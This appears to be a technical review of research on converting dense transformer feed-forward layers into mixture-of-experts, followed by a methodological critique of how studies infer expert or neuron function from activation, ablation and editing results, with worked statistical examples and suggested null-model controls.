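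Common-sense questions probably also understate the loss in accuracy. When Yin and Li reduced the share of neurons used in a 3-billion-parameter model from 25% to 15%, the common-sense average fell only from 61.5 to 61.2. The score fell from 40.5 to 38.1 on MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, and from 9.2 to 8.2 on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. The comparison gives no score for the dense model on MMLU or GSM8K, so the full loss on those tests could be considerably larger.

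With 15% of the neurons running in the frozen 3-billion-parameter model, choosing them by their up values gave 9.8 points more accuracy than choosing them by the gate. After 10 billion tokens of training under each rule, choosing by the gate was 1.5 points more accurate. Each trained model also did best near the share of neurons it had trained with, and running more neurons lowered its accuracy. Training evidently reorganised the network around the selection, so a record of which neurons the retrained model selects may not describe the original LLaMA. In this respect, the retrained model is more like a trained MoE than like the converted T5.

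### Cutting newer models into experts

Other researchers kept the idea of grouping neurons. In their 2023 work on dense-to-dynamic-k conversion, Szatkowski and colleagues cluster the neurons of a gated layer by their gate weights and split the other two matrices to match. Before the split they fine-tune the model with a penalty on

(Σ|a_i|)² / Σa_i²

where the a_i are a layer's neuron values. If m neurons have equal values and the rest are zero, this comes to exactly m, so the penalty works like a count of active neurons that also handles small values gracefully. Their router predicts the length of the vector that each expert would output, which is meaningful with or without exact zeros.

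In tests on GPT-2, the converted model's performance collapsed with GELU and no penalty. With the penalty, it did about as well as a ReLU version, so a model doesn't need activations of exactly zero as long as most of them are negligible.

Szatkowski and colleagues still replaced Gemma-2B's activation function with ReLU, and fine-tuning took about a billion tokens, less than 1% of the original training. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the converted model kept 98.7% of the original accuracy at 70% of the computation, 94.3% at 50% and 90.9% at 10%. MoEfication kept 92.2%, 75.4% and 77.5% at the same levels. These percentages make both methods look better than they are, because the original model answered only 68.4% of the questions correctly, and random guessing would keep 73% of that accuracy. The researchers attribute MoEfication's failure on Gemma to a few very large activations,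 common in large models, that prevent its router from learning reliably.

For image classifiers, Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache let the data decide how many experts a layer should have. Their method, in *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks*, has the following steps:

1. Run 640 images through a vision transformer and record the neuron activations for each of about 126,000 image patches.
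2. Cluster these activations, layer by layer, with an algorithm that finds the number of clusters itself.
3. For each cluster, collect the neurons whose activations vary most within it, until they account for 80% of the variance. These neurons form one expert.
4. Delete neurons that belong to no expert, and send each new patch to the expert whose average input it most resembles.

The experts may overlap, unlike those in MoEfication, and deleting neurons also saves memory. The ImageNet accuracy of DeiT-B, a model with 87 million parameters, fell from 81.73% to 68.54% right after the split, then recovered to 80.12% after 30 rounds of fine-tuning. The resulting model needed 36.3% fewer operations and had 32.4% fewer parameters than the original. The team's own adaptation of MoEfication reached 77.63% with 34.8% fewer operations, but didn't save memory.

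The algorithm found no separate clusters in the first six of DeiT-B's twelve layers, so these layers stayed whole. The researchers take this as a sign that early layers process general features, but a different clustering algorithm or a larger sample might still find groups there. The sample affected final accuracy with the smaller DeiT-S, where the standard deviation over three random draws was about one point with 640 images and 0.15 points with 2,240, according to the supplement to *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks*.

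The three approaches below differ mainly in how they trade further training against skipped work.

| Method | Model | Share that runs | Result, before and after | Further training | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEAL (Liu and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 50% of weights | perplexity 5.87, then 6.67 | none | up to 1.8 times across the models timed |
| Gate as router (Yin and Li) | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 25% of neurons, half of feed-forward weights | accuracy 67.7%, then 66.0% | about 30 billion tokens | feed-forward matrices only, on compressed models |
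| Expert extraction (*Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks*) | DeiT-B (images) | about 64% of operations | accuracy 81.73%, then 80.12% | 30 rounds on ImageNet | none given |

### Where the sparsity comes from

The vision transformers that Li and colleagues trained on random images or random labels also became sparse, though the data had some effect on how sparse. The network became sparser as the share of random labels rose to 70%. With all labels random, the first five layers became sparser and the later ones denser.

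Their proof that the first training step lowers active neurons is short enough to follow for squared error. Let a_j be the value of an active neuron and v_j its outgoing weights, so that the network's output is Σ a_j v_j, and let y be the correct answer. The derivative of the error ½‖Σ a_j v_j − y‖² with respect to one value a_i is

v_i · (Σ a_j v_j − y)

At the start of training, the outgoing weights are random and average zero. The products of v_i with y and with the weights of other neurons therefore also average zero, leaving only a_i‖v_i‖², which is positive. Training moves each value against its derivative, so a_i decreases. Intuitively, an untrained neuron adds noise to the output, and adding less noise is the quickest way to reduce the error.

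The argument holds only at the start of training, because after the first step the outgoing weights depend on the answers. It also concerns ReLU, so it does not explain the many small values in SwiGLU models. But in T5 the share of active neurons kept falling for some time before levelling off, which fits Li and colleagues' tentative view that the training process is the main cause.

Evidence of learned function therefore has to come from which neurons are active on which inputs, not from how few are active. A network trained on random labels would be a good control, because any grouping that appears equally clearly there does not reflect a division of meaningful work.

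### Different numbers of experts for different tokens

Szatkowski and colleagues observed that the number of active neurons in GPT-2 varies a great deal from token to token, so instead of fixing k they let the number of experts vary too. Their dynamic-k rule runs expert i whenever

R_i ≥ τ · max R

where R_i is the router's prediction of the length of the expert's output, max R is the largest such prediction for the token, and τ is a constant between 0 and 1 that users can change at any time without retraining. With τ = 0.1 and invented predictions of 4, 2.4, 0.6 and 0.2, the threshold is 0.4 and three experts run. If the predictions are 4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, only one does.

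The number of experts that run depends on how evenly the predicted contributions are spread. If the predictions were 0.2 for all four experts, all four would run, although together they would hardly change the hidden state. Szatkowski and colleagues describe the rule as dividing computation between easy and hard inputs, but whether the spread is related to difficulty is an empirical question.

The paper's evidence that harder inputs need more computation is suggestive at best. It maps how many experts a converted vision transformer ran on each patch of selected photographs, and the model used more on regions that matter for the content than on the background. But important regions are not always difficult. A clear view of a dog's face, for example, is important for recognising the dog and also easy to process. The count also varies between layers, so a token may use many experts in one layer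 and few in another. A direct test would compare the number of experts used on each token with the model's prediction error on that token, while holding the kind of token constant.

Comparing whole tasks, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) found only weak evidence that harder tasks need more computation. Gemma3 models tended to tolerate more skipping on tasks they were good at, but there was no clear trend. In LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by gradually filling in a masked text, the order was partly the reverse of what one would expect. It tolerated more skipping on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, than on ARC-Challenge, which has school-level ones. One likely reason is that a model that does badly on a test has little accuracy to lose, so tolerance for skipping is a doubtful measure of how much computation a task needs.

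Yin and Li's results also suggest that a model does not need to vary the number of neurons it uses from token to token. Their models use the same number for every token and, with 15% of neurons in use, score at most 2.7 points below the dense originals on common-sense tasks. Szatkowski and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a fixed number may suit a model trained under the same restriction. The large differences between tokens in a dense network may then arise partly because its training did not limit how many neurons a token could use.

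## What did the routing patterns of converted networks show?

After measuring the accuracy of their converted networks, Zhang and colleagues looked at which experts the routers selected. They split each encoder layer of T5-Small, fine-tuned on SST-2 film reviews, into 64 experts. For each input, the router selected about 13 of these experts (20%).

### General and input-specific experts

If the network used its experts evenly, each would run on 20% of inputs. In the converted T5-Small, some ran on more than 80% and others on less than 10%. The routers had learned only to predict activations, without a load-balancing loss, so the imbalance comes mainly from the dense network's activity.

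Some experts run rarely partly because others run often. The router selects about 13 of a layer's 64 experts for each input, so an expert runs on about 20% of inputs on average. If ten experts each ran on 80% of inputs, they would account for an average of eight of the 13 selections, and the other 54 experts would run on only about 9% of inputs on average.

Zhang and colleagues then sampled 10,000 inputs for each expert in the last encoder layer. They measured how much an expert's inputs resembled each other (self-similarity) and how much they resembled the inputs of other experts (inter-similarity). Both values were low and close together for the experts that ran most often. The experts that ran least often had much higher self-similarity than inter-similarity, so each one's inputs formed a cluster.

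They concluded that converted models have general experts, which work for most inputs, and input-specific experts, which "may work in specific domains or tasks". But all the inputs came from one task on film reviews, and an expert might run much more or less often on other kinds of input. For example, an expert that runs on 80% of the film reviews might hardly ever run on program code.

### How much follows from frequency alone

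*MoEfication* does not report whether the frequencies could produce this pattern by themselves. The test below is this text's own analysis.

If two experts each run on 80% of inputs, both must run on at least 60% of all inputs (80 + 80 − 100 = 60). Each expert therefore shares at least three quarters of its inputs with the other, so the two sets must be similar. Experts that each run on only 10% of inputs may share none.

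We can work out how strong this effect is if similarity means the cosine of the angle between two hidden states. Let f be the share of inputs on which each expert runs, and o the share on which both run. Scale every hidden state to length one, and let d be the difference between the average input that only the first expert processes and the average input that only the second processes. Then

average self-similarity − inter-similarity = ½ (1 − o/f)² ‖d‖²

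For two experts that are each active on 80% of inputs, o is at least 0.6, so (1 − o/f)² is at most 1/16. For two experts that are each active on 10% of inputs and share none, this factor is 1. Even if d were the same for both pairs, the gap for the frequent experts would be at most a sixteenth of the gap for the rare ones. The frequent experts' nearly equal similarities are therefore very weak evidence that they have no preferences.

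Frequency does not explain the rare experts' clusters in the same way. If each expert received a random 10% of inputs, self-similarity would roughly equal inter-similarity, and d would be close to zero. The clusters are therefore real, but two features of the method would produce some clustering even if the experts did not have separate functions.

Because the router chooses experts by the hidden state, routing alone can make a rarely used expert's inputs more similar to each other. Suppose an expert ran whenever the hidden state lay far enough along some arbitrary direction, and that positions along this direction followed a bell curve. The top 10% of inputs would lie on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 80% only 0.35. The extra similarity among an expert's inputs grows with the square of this distance, so it would be about 25 times as large for the rare expert,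 even though the direction was arbitrary. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) makes a related argument about trained MoEs, that similar hidden states lead to similar expert use because the routers are linear.

The researchers had also built the experts by grouping neurons that were active together. Inputs that activate a whole group have at least those active neurons in common.

Random input sets with the same sizes and overlaps as the real ones would be a good control for frequency. Any part of the real gap that exceeds the gap between the random sets depends on what the inputs are, and dividing that excess by (1 − o/f)² would put frequent and rare experts on the same scale. Repeating the analysis with sets chosen along arbitrary directions, at matching frequencies, would then show how much of the excess any router would produce. Using random groups of neurons would similarly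 show how much any grouping would produce.

### Assigning functions to neurons

Several of the same researchers later tested for function more directly in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They labelled single neurons by function, then checked whether neurons with the same label share an expert. They studied the encoders of two models, each with 16 experts per expert layer. One was a T5 that they split using MoEfication but ran with every expert active, so it computed exactly what the original did. The other was Switch Transformer, which was trained as an MoE.

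They defined 576 narrow functions, each a choice between two classes of text:

- 529 semantic functions, each of which distinguishes two senses of a word, with 100 sentences per sense
- 39 knowledge functions, each of which distinguishes true statements of one relation from false ones, which the researchers made by swapping in a random entity
- 8 task functions, from sentence-classification tests such as SST-2 and MNLI.

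A neuron's value for a text was its highest activation on any token. To score a neuron for a function, the researchers ranked the texts from highest to lowest value and computed the average precision. For example, suppose four texts have the values 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the first and third are in the positive class. The fraction of positive texts is 1/1 up to the first text and 2/3 up to the third, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. The researchers also ranked the texts in the opposite order and kept the better score, so 0.5 means that the neuron is useless for the function and 1 means that it separates the classes perfectly.

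The best of several thousand neurons will score well partly by luck, so randomly initialised models served as a baseline. The best neurons in the trained models scored clearly higher than the best in the baseline models. The best scores for task functions rose towards the later layers, while those for semantic and knowledge functions hardly changed with depth.

The researchers then took the top 1% of neurons in each layer for every function. Functions of the same type, such as two semantic functions, shared more of these neurons than functions of different types. But knowledge and task functions also shared more neurons than they did in the random models, so some neurons worked well for both.

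### Are neurons with the same function in the same expert?

If the grouping had nothing to do with function, the top neurons would be distributed randomly among the experts. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues counted them in each expert, added up the counts for all functions of one type, and called the expert "functional" if the probability of a total that high by chance was below 0.001. They ran the same test on random groups of neurons, averaging over 1,000 random splits. In an appendix, they tested each narrow function separately. The table gives the percentage of experts that passed.

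| Test | T5, random groups | T5, converted experts | Switch, random groups | Switch, its own experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All semantic functions together | 25.2 | 33.8 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
| All knowledge functions together | 6.1 | 21.4 | 5.2 | 26.0 |
| All task functions together | 0.7 | 12.0 | 0.3 | 21.9 |
| One semantic function at a time | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 13.8 |
| One knowledge function at a time | 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
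| One task function at a time | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 12.4 |

At a threshold of 0.001, about 0.1% of random groups of neurons should pass the test, but for the semantic functions together, a quarter passed. The test assumes that the functions are independent. In fact, the same neurons rank near the top for many functions, so a random group that contains a few of these neurons gets a high count. Of the 33.8% of T5's experts that count as semantic, three quarters could therefore have passed without any grouping by function.

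The separate tests do not have this problem, and random groups pass them at the expected rate of 0.1%. T5's experts pass 30 to 39 times as often, which is good evidence that neurons with the same label gather in the same experts. But with 16 experts per layer, a pass rate of 3% to 4% means that about one expert passes for every two layers, so for most functions, most layers have no expert that passes.

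Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also report how strongly the top neurons concentrate in functional experts. For task functions in T5, the concentration is 3.28 times the average with the converted experts and 0.22 times with random groups. These figures overstate the difference, because the measure is zero when there is no functional expert, as in most random splits.

Even the separate tests do not show that the experts are units of function. The labels come from activations, and MoEfication groups neurons that respond to similar inputs, so two neurons that are active on the same texts will get similar scores for every function and tend to be placed in the same expert. Comparing the experts with random groups confirms that the grouping worked, but it is not independent evidence of what the groups do. The Switch Transformer result avoids this circularity because nobody sorted its neurons by their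 activity.

### What happened when the researchers disturbed an expert

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested whether the experts matter by adding random noise to the activations of all neurons in selected experts of T5. They worked in the last four layers, where the task functions are strongest, and split each layer into 96 experts so that they could perturb the neurons in smaller steps. They ranked the experts by their scores on four data sets, then measured accuracy on those four and on five others.

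Adding noise to the top 10% of experts in these layers, about 3% of all experts in the encoder, cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of random guessing. Once the share rose above 6%, disturbing experts reduced accuracy more than disturbing the same number of individually top-ranked neurons, both on all nine data sets taken together and on the five new ones. The researchers infer that the neurons in an expert work together.

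This experiment shows that the disturbed experts were important for classification, but it gives little evidence of specialisation. All nine data sets test task functions, and the experiment did not measure whether the model could still distinguish word senses or recognise true statements. The comparison includes random neurons but no randomly chosen experts. Accuracy also fell on the data sets that were not used to choose the experts, which is equally consistent with a shared task ability and with general damage.

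Using noise as the disturbance makes general damage more likely. The noise had a variance of 4, chosen to match the size of T5's activations. But only a few percent of T5's neurons are active on a typical input, so the noise mostly switched on neurons that would have been silent. Setting these experts' activations to zero would have shown more directly what the model loses without them.

The researchers restricted the router in the last four layers of Switch Transformer to functional experts, or to an equal number of non-functional ones, and then fine-tuned parts of the model on 128 examples. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 74.5% with the functional experts, 72.8% with the non-functional ones and 73.2% with no restriction. The functional experts did better than the non-functional ones on every task, but often by less than a point, and the standard deviation between repeated runs was as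 high as four points. Fine-tuning may also have let the remaining experts take over some functions of the excluded ones.

### When the grouping appeared in training

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also trained both models from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 5,000. For T5, they applied the grouping from the finished model to all earlier copies. The share of functional experts in T5 rose quickly and then stayed fairly level. In Switch Transformer it fluctuated strongly at around 20,000 steps and settled later than in T5, perhaps because an expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends to it.

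They then ranked the experts by their score for each function and correlated the rankings of neighbouring copies. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for experts, but only after about 75% for single neurons. They conclude that a transformer first builds a coarse modular structure and then refines what each neuron does.

An expert's score is an average over many neurons, and averages fluctuate less than single values. The researchers checked for this with random groups, which also settled more slowly than the real experts. But random groups all have nearly the same average, so small fluctuations can reorder them. Groups of similar neurons differ more from each other and keep their order more easily. The real experts could therefore settle sooner even if all neurons changed at the same pace. A correlation of 0.9 over 5,000 steps also doesn't rule out large changes over the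 remaining 170,000. A better test would correlate each copy with the finished model.

### Evidence from larger models

No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the similarity comparison or the disturbance test on a larger converted model. The closest is *ExpertWeaver*, in which Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recorded the gate activations of Qwen2.5-7B on five examples from each of 48 language tasks. They found "universal" neurons that were highly active on every task and "specialised" neurons whose activity was similar on related tasks. Most of the specialised neurons were in the middle layers.

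Zhao and colleagues measured neurons before conversion, so their results are not a routing pattern. Their measure is also biased towards calling rarely active neurons specialised. It counts a neuron as specialised if the standard deviation across tasks of its average activation, divided by the mean, exceeds 0.6. Suppose a neuron is either fully on or fully off for a whole text, and is on in a random share p of texts, regardless of task. With five texts per task, the expected ratio is about √((1 − p) / 5p), which is 0.22 for p = 0.8 and 1.34 for p = 0.1. The rarer neuron would count as specialised even though its activation doesn't depend on the task. Real activations, averaged over all the tokens in a text, should vary less, but the bias is in the same direction.

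Their conversion method makes the division permanent by putting the most active neurons into an expert that always runs. *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* (2025) does the same with the neurons that are active most often. Models converted this way have a general expert by design, so its existence is no longer a finding.

Bamba, Chavan and colleagues (2026), in *DOT-MoE*, examined a converted Qwen2.5-7B. Their router used the experts fairly evenly in most layers, unlike the one in T5-Small, but they had trained it with a load-balancing loss. They also plotted the experts' outputs from one layer in two dimensions. Each expert's outputs formed a separate cluster, which they took as a sign that experts process distinct types of input. But each expert computes its output with its own neurons and outgoing weights, so the outputs could form separate clusters even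 if every expert received the same inputs.

In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) found that layers that run only a few experts at a time can approximate the feed-forward layers of dense language models well on the models' real hidden states, but not on random Gaussian inputs. The Gaussian comparison is the sort of control that the routing studies lack, and it shows that the mixture-like behaviour depends on how real hidden states are distributed, not just on the layer's weights.

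The best evidence that separate neurons serve separate functions comes from dense models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations in six of them. Removing the neurons that mattered most for one language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models then made grammatical errors but could mostly still reason. After neurons for physical reasoning were removed, the models wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions. Language was the most selective domain, so the language figures are the most favourable case.

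Neuroscientists call it a double dissociation when damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a different part does the reverse. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues did not test for one in T5. Saha, Bergen and Khosla did, in small recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks (*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, 2026). Their results suggest that grouping neurons can miss separate functions. The researchers scored how selectively ablations damaged two unrelated tasks. In networks with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, dividing the neurons gave a score of 0.59. In networks with tanh activations, even a search for the best division gave only 0.08, but rotating the activation space before dividing it gave 0.37.

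MoEfication only reorders neurons, so it can't find parts that appear only after a rotation of the layer's activations. If a converted model has no expert for some function, the function may still have its own directions in those activations, spread over neurons in many experts.

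## What can go wrong when function is inferred from activation?

Several findings about T5's experts had simpler explanations, such as how often an expert runs or how the researchers had grouped its neurons. The same kinds of error have affected studies of single neurons, attention layers and a computer chip. Most of the evidence below comes from outside MoEs, but the errors and the checks against them also apply to experts.

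### Base rates and searching

Suppose an MoE layer has 64 experts and runs 8 of them on each token. It processes 100,000 tokens, of which 10% are code. One expert receives 12,500 tokens, the average for the layer, and 5,000 of them are code. Code therefore makes up 40% of this expert's tokens, four times the base rate. A researcher might label it the code expert on that basis, even though 60% of its tokens are not code.

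But the expert does not process the other half of the code tokens (5,000), and 60% of the tokens it does process are not code. Eight experts process each code token, so the layer makes 80,000 selections for code, and this expert accounts for about 6% of them.

The 40% figure also depends on which texts the researchers used. The router selects the expert for 50% of code tokens and for 8.3% of other tokens (7,500 out of 90,000). In the table, these two rates stay fixed and only the share of code in the text changes.

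| Code in the text | Tokens the expert receives | Code among them | Multiple of the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,750 | 5.7% | 5.7 |
| 10% | 12,500 | 40% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 29,167 | 86% | 1.7 |

The expert behaves the same way in all three rows. On a programmer's files it looks like a dedicated code expert, and on a mixture with little code it seems to process mostly other text. The two selection rates describe it better than either of the last two columns, because they don't change with the mixture.

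Researchers usually find such an expert by searching through many comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance. With 64 experts and 50 categories of text, one layer gives 3,200 comparisons. If routing ignored the categories entirely, about three would still pass a significance threshold of 0.001. Chance matches are especially misleading in small categories. If each category had only 80 tokens, an expert would receive 10 of them on average, but the highest of the 3,200 counts would typically be about 21. The search would then find an expert that received twice its expected share of, say, chemical formulas by chance.

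Chance alone can't explain the 5,000 code tokens. With 10,000 independent tokens per category, the highest count by chance would be only about 1,360, compared with an average of 1,250. But tokens from the same file are not independent, so if all the code came from a few files by one programmer, the expert might be responding to that programmer's variable names. Researchers can guard against both chance and source-specific patterns by choosing the expert and the category on one set of documents and measuring the excess on another set from different sources.

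### Reading only the top examples

A common way to label a unit is to read the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this on about 625,000 sentences from four collections. They represented each sentence by one of BERT's final hidden states, which has 768 entries, and listed the ten sentences with the highest value for a given entry. (They call the entries neurons, but these are parts of the hidden state, not neurons of a feed-forward network.)

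For entry 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In those from novels, characters took things out of pockets and cases. Someone who looked at only one collection could have confidently mislabeled the entry.

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators lists of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were random or were the top examples for one entry of the activation vector, meaning those that activated it most strongly. Both annotators of a list saw a pattern for 80% of the entries, compared with 14% of the random lists. But when the researchers replaced the entries with random directions in the same space, both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of cases. A clear pattern among top examples is therefore very weak evidence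 that the network uses a direction for anything. The patterns also changed with the collection of sentences, and each entry had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

The researchers explain this mainly by the geometry of the hidden states. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the far end of almost any direction contains a group of related sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, so the group at the far end differs between collections. The annotators may also have seen some patterns that weren't there, since one reported 0.56 patterns per list and another 1.6.

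Routers probably have the same problem, since an expert's inputs can resemble each other even when the router selects them along an arbitrary direction. Top examples are therefore a poor basis for naming experts, and researchers dispute some of the existing names.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also found directions with a consistent meaning when they used all the sentences, not just the top ten. They sorted the sentences by the value of an entry and split them into five equal groups. A pair of word and entry passed if the word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Only two of the 120 possible orders of five groups are steady, so 1.7% of pairs would pass by chance. Within single collections, 23% to 30% of pairs passed. In all four collections, 1.9% passed, compared with less than one in ten million expected from independent chance results. Some entries therefore track the same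 words across very different texts.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may not be subject to the illusion because it studies neurons that promote one particular next word, and because the top examples for each neuron come from at least two parts of a varied text collection. The first reason is stronger, since a neuron's outgoing weights don't depend on which texts the researchers choose. Two sources are not many, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came from only one kind of text.

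### Selectivity is not importance

A unit may respond to one kind of input and still matter little to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in image classifiers. They measured how selective each unit was with the index

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that treats all classes alike scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. With selection rates in place of activations, the code expert above would score (0.5 − 0.083) / (0.5 + 0.083) = 0.71.

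The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's error grew, to test whether more selective units mattered more. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers there was no relationship.

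Overall error can hide damage to a single class, though. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), measured each class separately and found that some units matter for particular classes. They mattered more than random directions, which the researchers produced by rotating the space of activations, but the difference was small for overall accuracy. An ablation of the code expert should therefore measure performance on code separately, because an average over all text could hide a loss there.

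Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that single-unit ablation has a more basic limitation. If several units carry the same information, removing one of them does little, even when the information is essential. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore intervened during training, with the loss

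loss = prediction error − α · average selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. In ResNet18, a common image classifier, the penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. When the penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with no penalty. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at a high setting.

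The network could have spread its selectivity over combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that their selectivity had fallen too. So these networks didn't need most of the selectivity they normally learn. The result covers only image classifiers in which every unit runs on every input, so it doesn't show that an MoE could do without selective experts. But it does show that a network may learn a conspicuous pattern that doesn't help it.

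The same two researchers' position paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), takes a vague idea about selective neurons and strengthens it step by step until an experiment could refute it. When the idea is applied to a network's experts, the middle steps resemble the claims set out earlier, which range from an expert being selected more often for code to its removal harming performance on code. The strongest version would also predict that this harm grows with the expert's preference for code, and that it exceeds the harm from removing a direction spread over many experts. The second comparison also tests the rival explanation that the spread-out direction matters more than the individual expert.

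Much current work does not yet meet this standard. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that studies using interventions come closer than others, but that their hypotheses are often only weakly to moderately falsifiable. Its recommendations include clear criteria for success and failure.

### Ablation can mislead in both directions

A large effect from ablating a part does not reveal what that part does. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a simulated 1970s chip whose workings engineers understand completely. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

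Some transistors were necessary only for Donkey Kong, and others only for another game. The chip has no separate parts for separate games. Its transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and the games happen to use these operations differently. But by the usual standard of neuroscience, the result is a double dissociation, which would suggest that each game has its own part.

Recording activity was no more reliable. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of those shown had a direct role in setting that brightness. Jonas and Kording think the switching rates probably reflected different stages of the game.

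A chip is a harsh test for these methods because a single broken transistor can stop everything, while neural networks usually tolerate small losses. An expert is also a much larger part than a transistor. But the problem comes from choosing behaviours that are too broad, and "writing code" is about as broad as running a video game. It includes matching brackets, tracking variable names and recalling the names of functions, and an expert needed for any of these could also be needed in ordinary prose. Jonas and Kording suggest that we would learn more from lesions if the chip performed a single operation over and over. The equivalent for an expert would be to test narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in both code and prose.

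A small effect is ambiguous as well, because the rest of the network may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of a layer's importance:

- The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred next word. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate this without changing the network.
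- The total effect is how much the score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output for another prompt and let all later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal should also disturb the layers that depend on it. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. If a middle layer directly contributed 10 points to the score of "baseball", removing it would lower the score by only about 3.

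The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have made it robust to missing parts. Why networks compensate remains unclear. The experiment removed whole attention and feed-forward layers in one dense model, so the 70% figure may not apply to experts. An MoE can also compensate through routing, because removing an expert changes the hidden state that later routers receive, and they may then select different experts. A small ablation effect would be easier to interpret if researchers also measured the expert's direct effect and removed several related experts together.

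Changing a model's behaviour by editing one part is also poor evidence that the part normally produces the behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact with causal tracing, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of the right answer, here 0.923 for Seattle.
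2. Add noise to the words "The Space Needle", which lowers this probability to 0.001.
3. Copy the original outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward layers into the noisy run and measure how much of the probability returns.

Tracing identifies the layers that restore the answer, but its results barely helped predict how well edits would work. If those layers stored the fact, editing should work best there. The edits used ROME, a method that rewrites one matrix in a feed-forward network so that the model gives a new, false answer. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

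These percentages may exaggerate how little tracing matters. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. However, Hase and colleagues report the same conclusion for other editing methods, models and data sets. They also designed an editing task to closely match causal tracing by requiring the edit to restore the right answer despite the noise. Tracing predicted success on this task to some extent, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

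If changing one expert stops a model from writing code, the behaviour can be blocked at that expert, but other experts may still do most of the computation needed to write code.

### Results without a null model

A finding about a trained network means little if an untrained network would give the same result. Leavitt and Morcos describe a well-known case involving saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues reset all of a network's weights to random values and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. Some maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

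Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks that break hidden states into candidate features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Automated interpretability scores for the features did not separate these transformers from trained ones. Such scores typically measure how well a language model can predict when a feature is active from a short written description of it.

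One likely reason is that text itself has structure. Even a transformer with random weights starts from the same vector for every occurrence of the word "return", so a feature can respond reliably to that word although the network has learned nothing about it. An untrained router would probably also send most occurrences of "return" to the same few experts, at least in the early layers. Counts of which words go to which experts would then show clear patterns that didn't come from training.

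A trained network's features can still be meaningful when an untrained network gets the same score, because one network may have features for single words while the other has features for abstract ideas. But the score is then no evidence that training produced anything interesting, so researchers need a measure on which the trained network does better.

The right null model depends on the claim. An untrained copy of the network shows how much of a routing pattern comes from the text and the architecture. Random groups of neurons, as in the T5 study, show how much comes from the statistics of the test. Sending tokens to random experts in a trained MoE instead tests whether the choice of expert affects the output.

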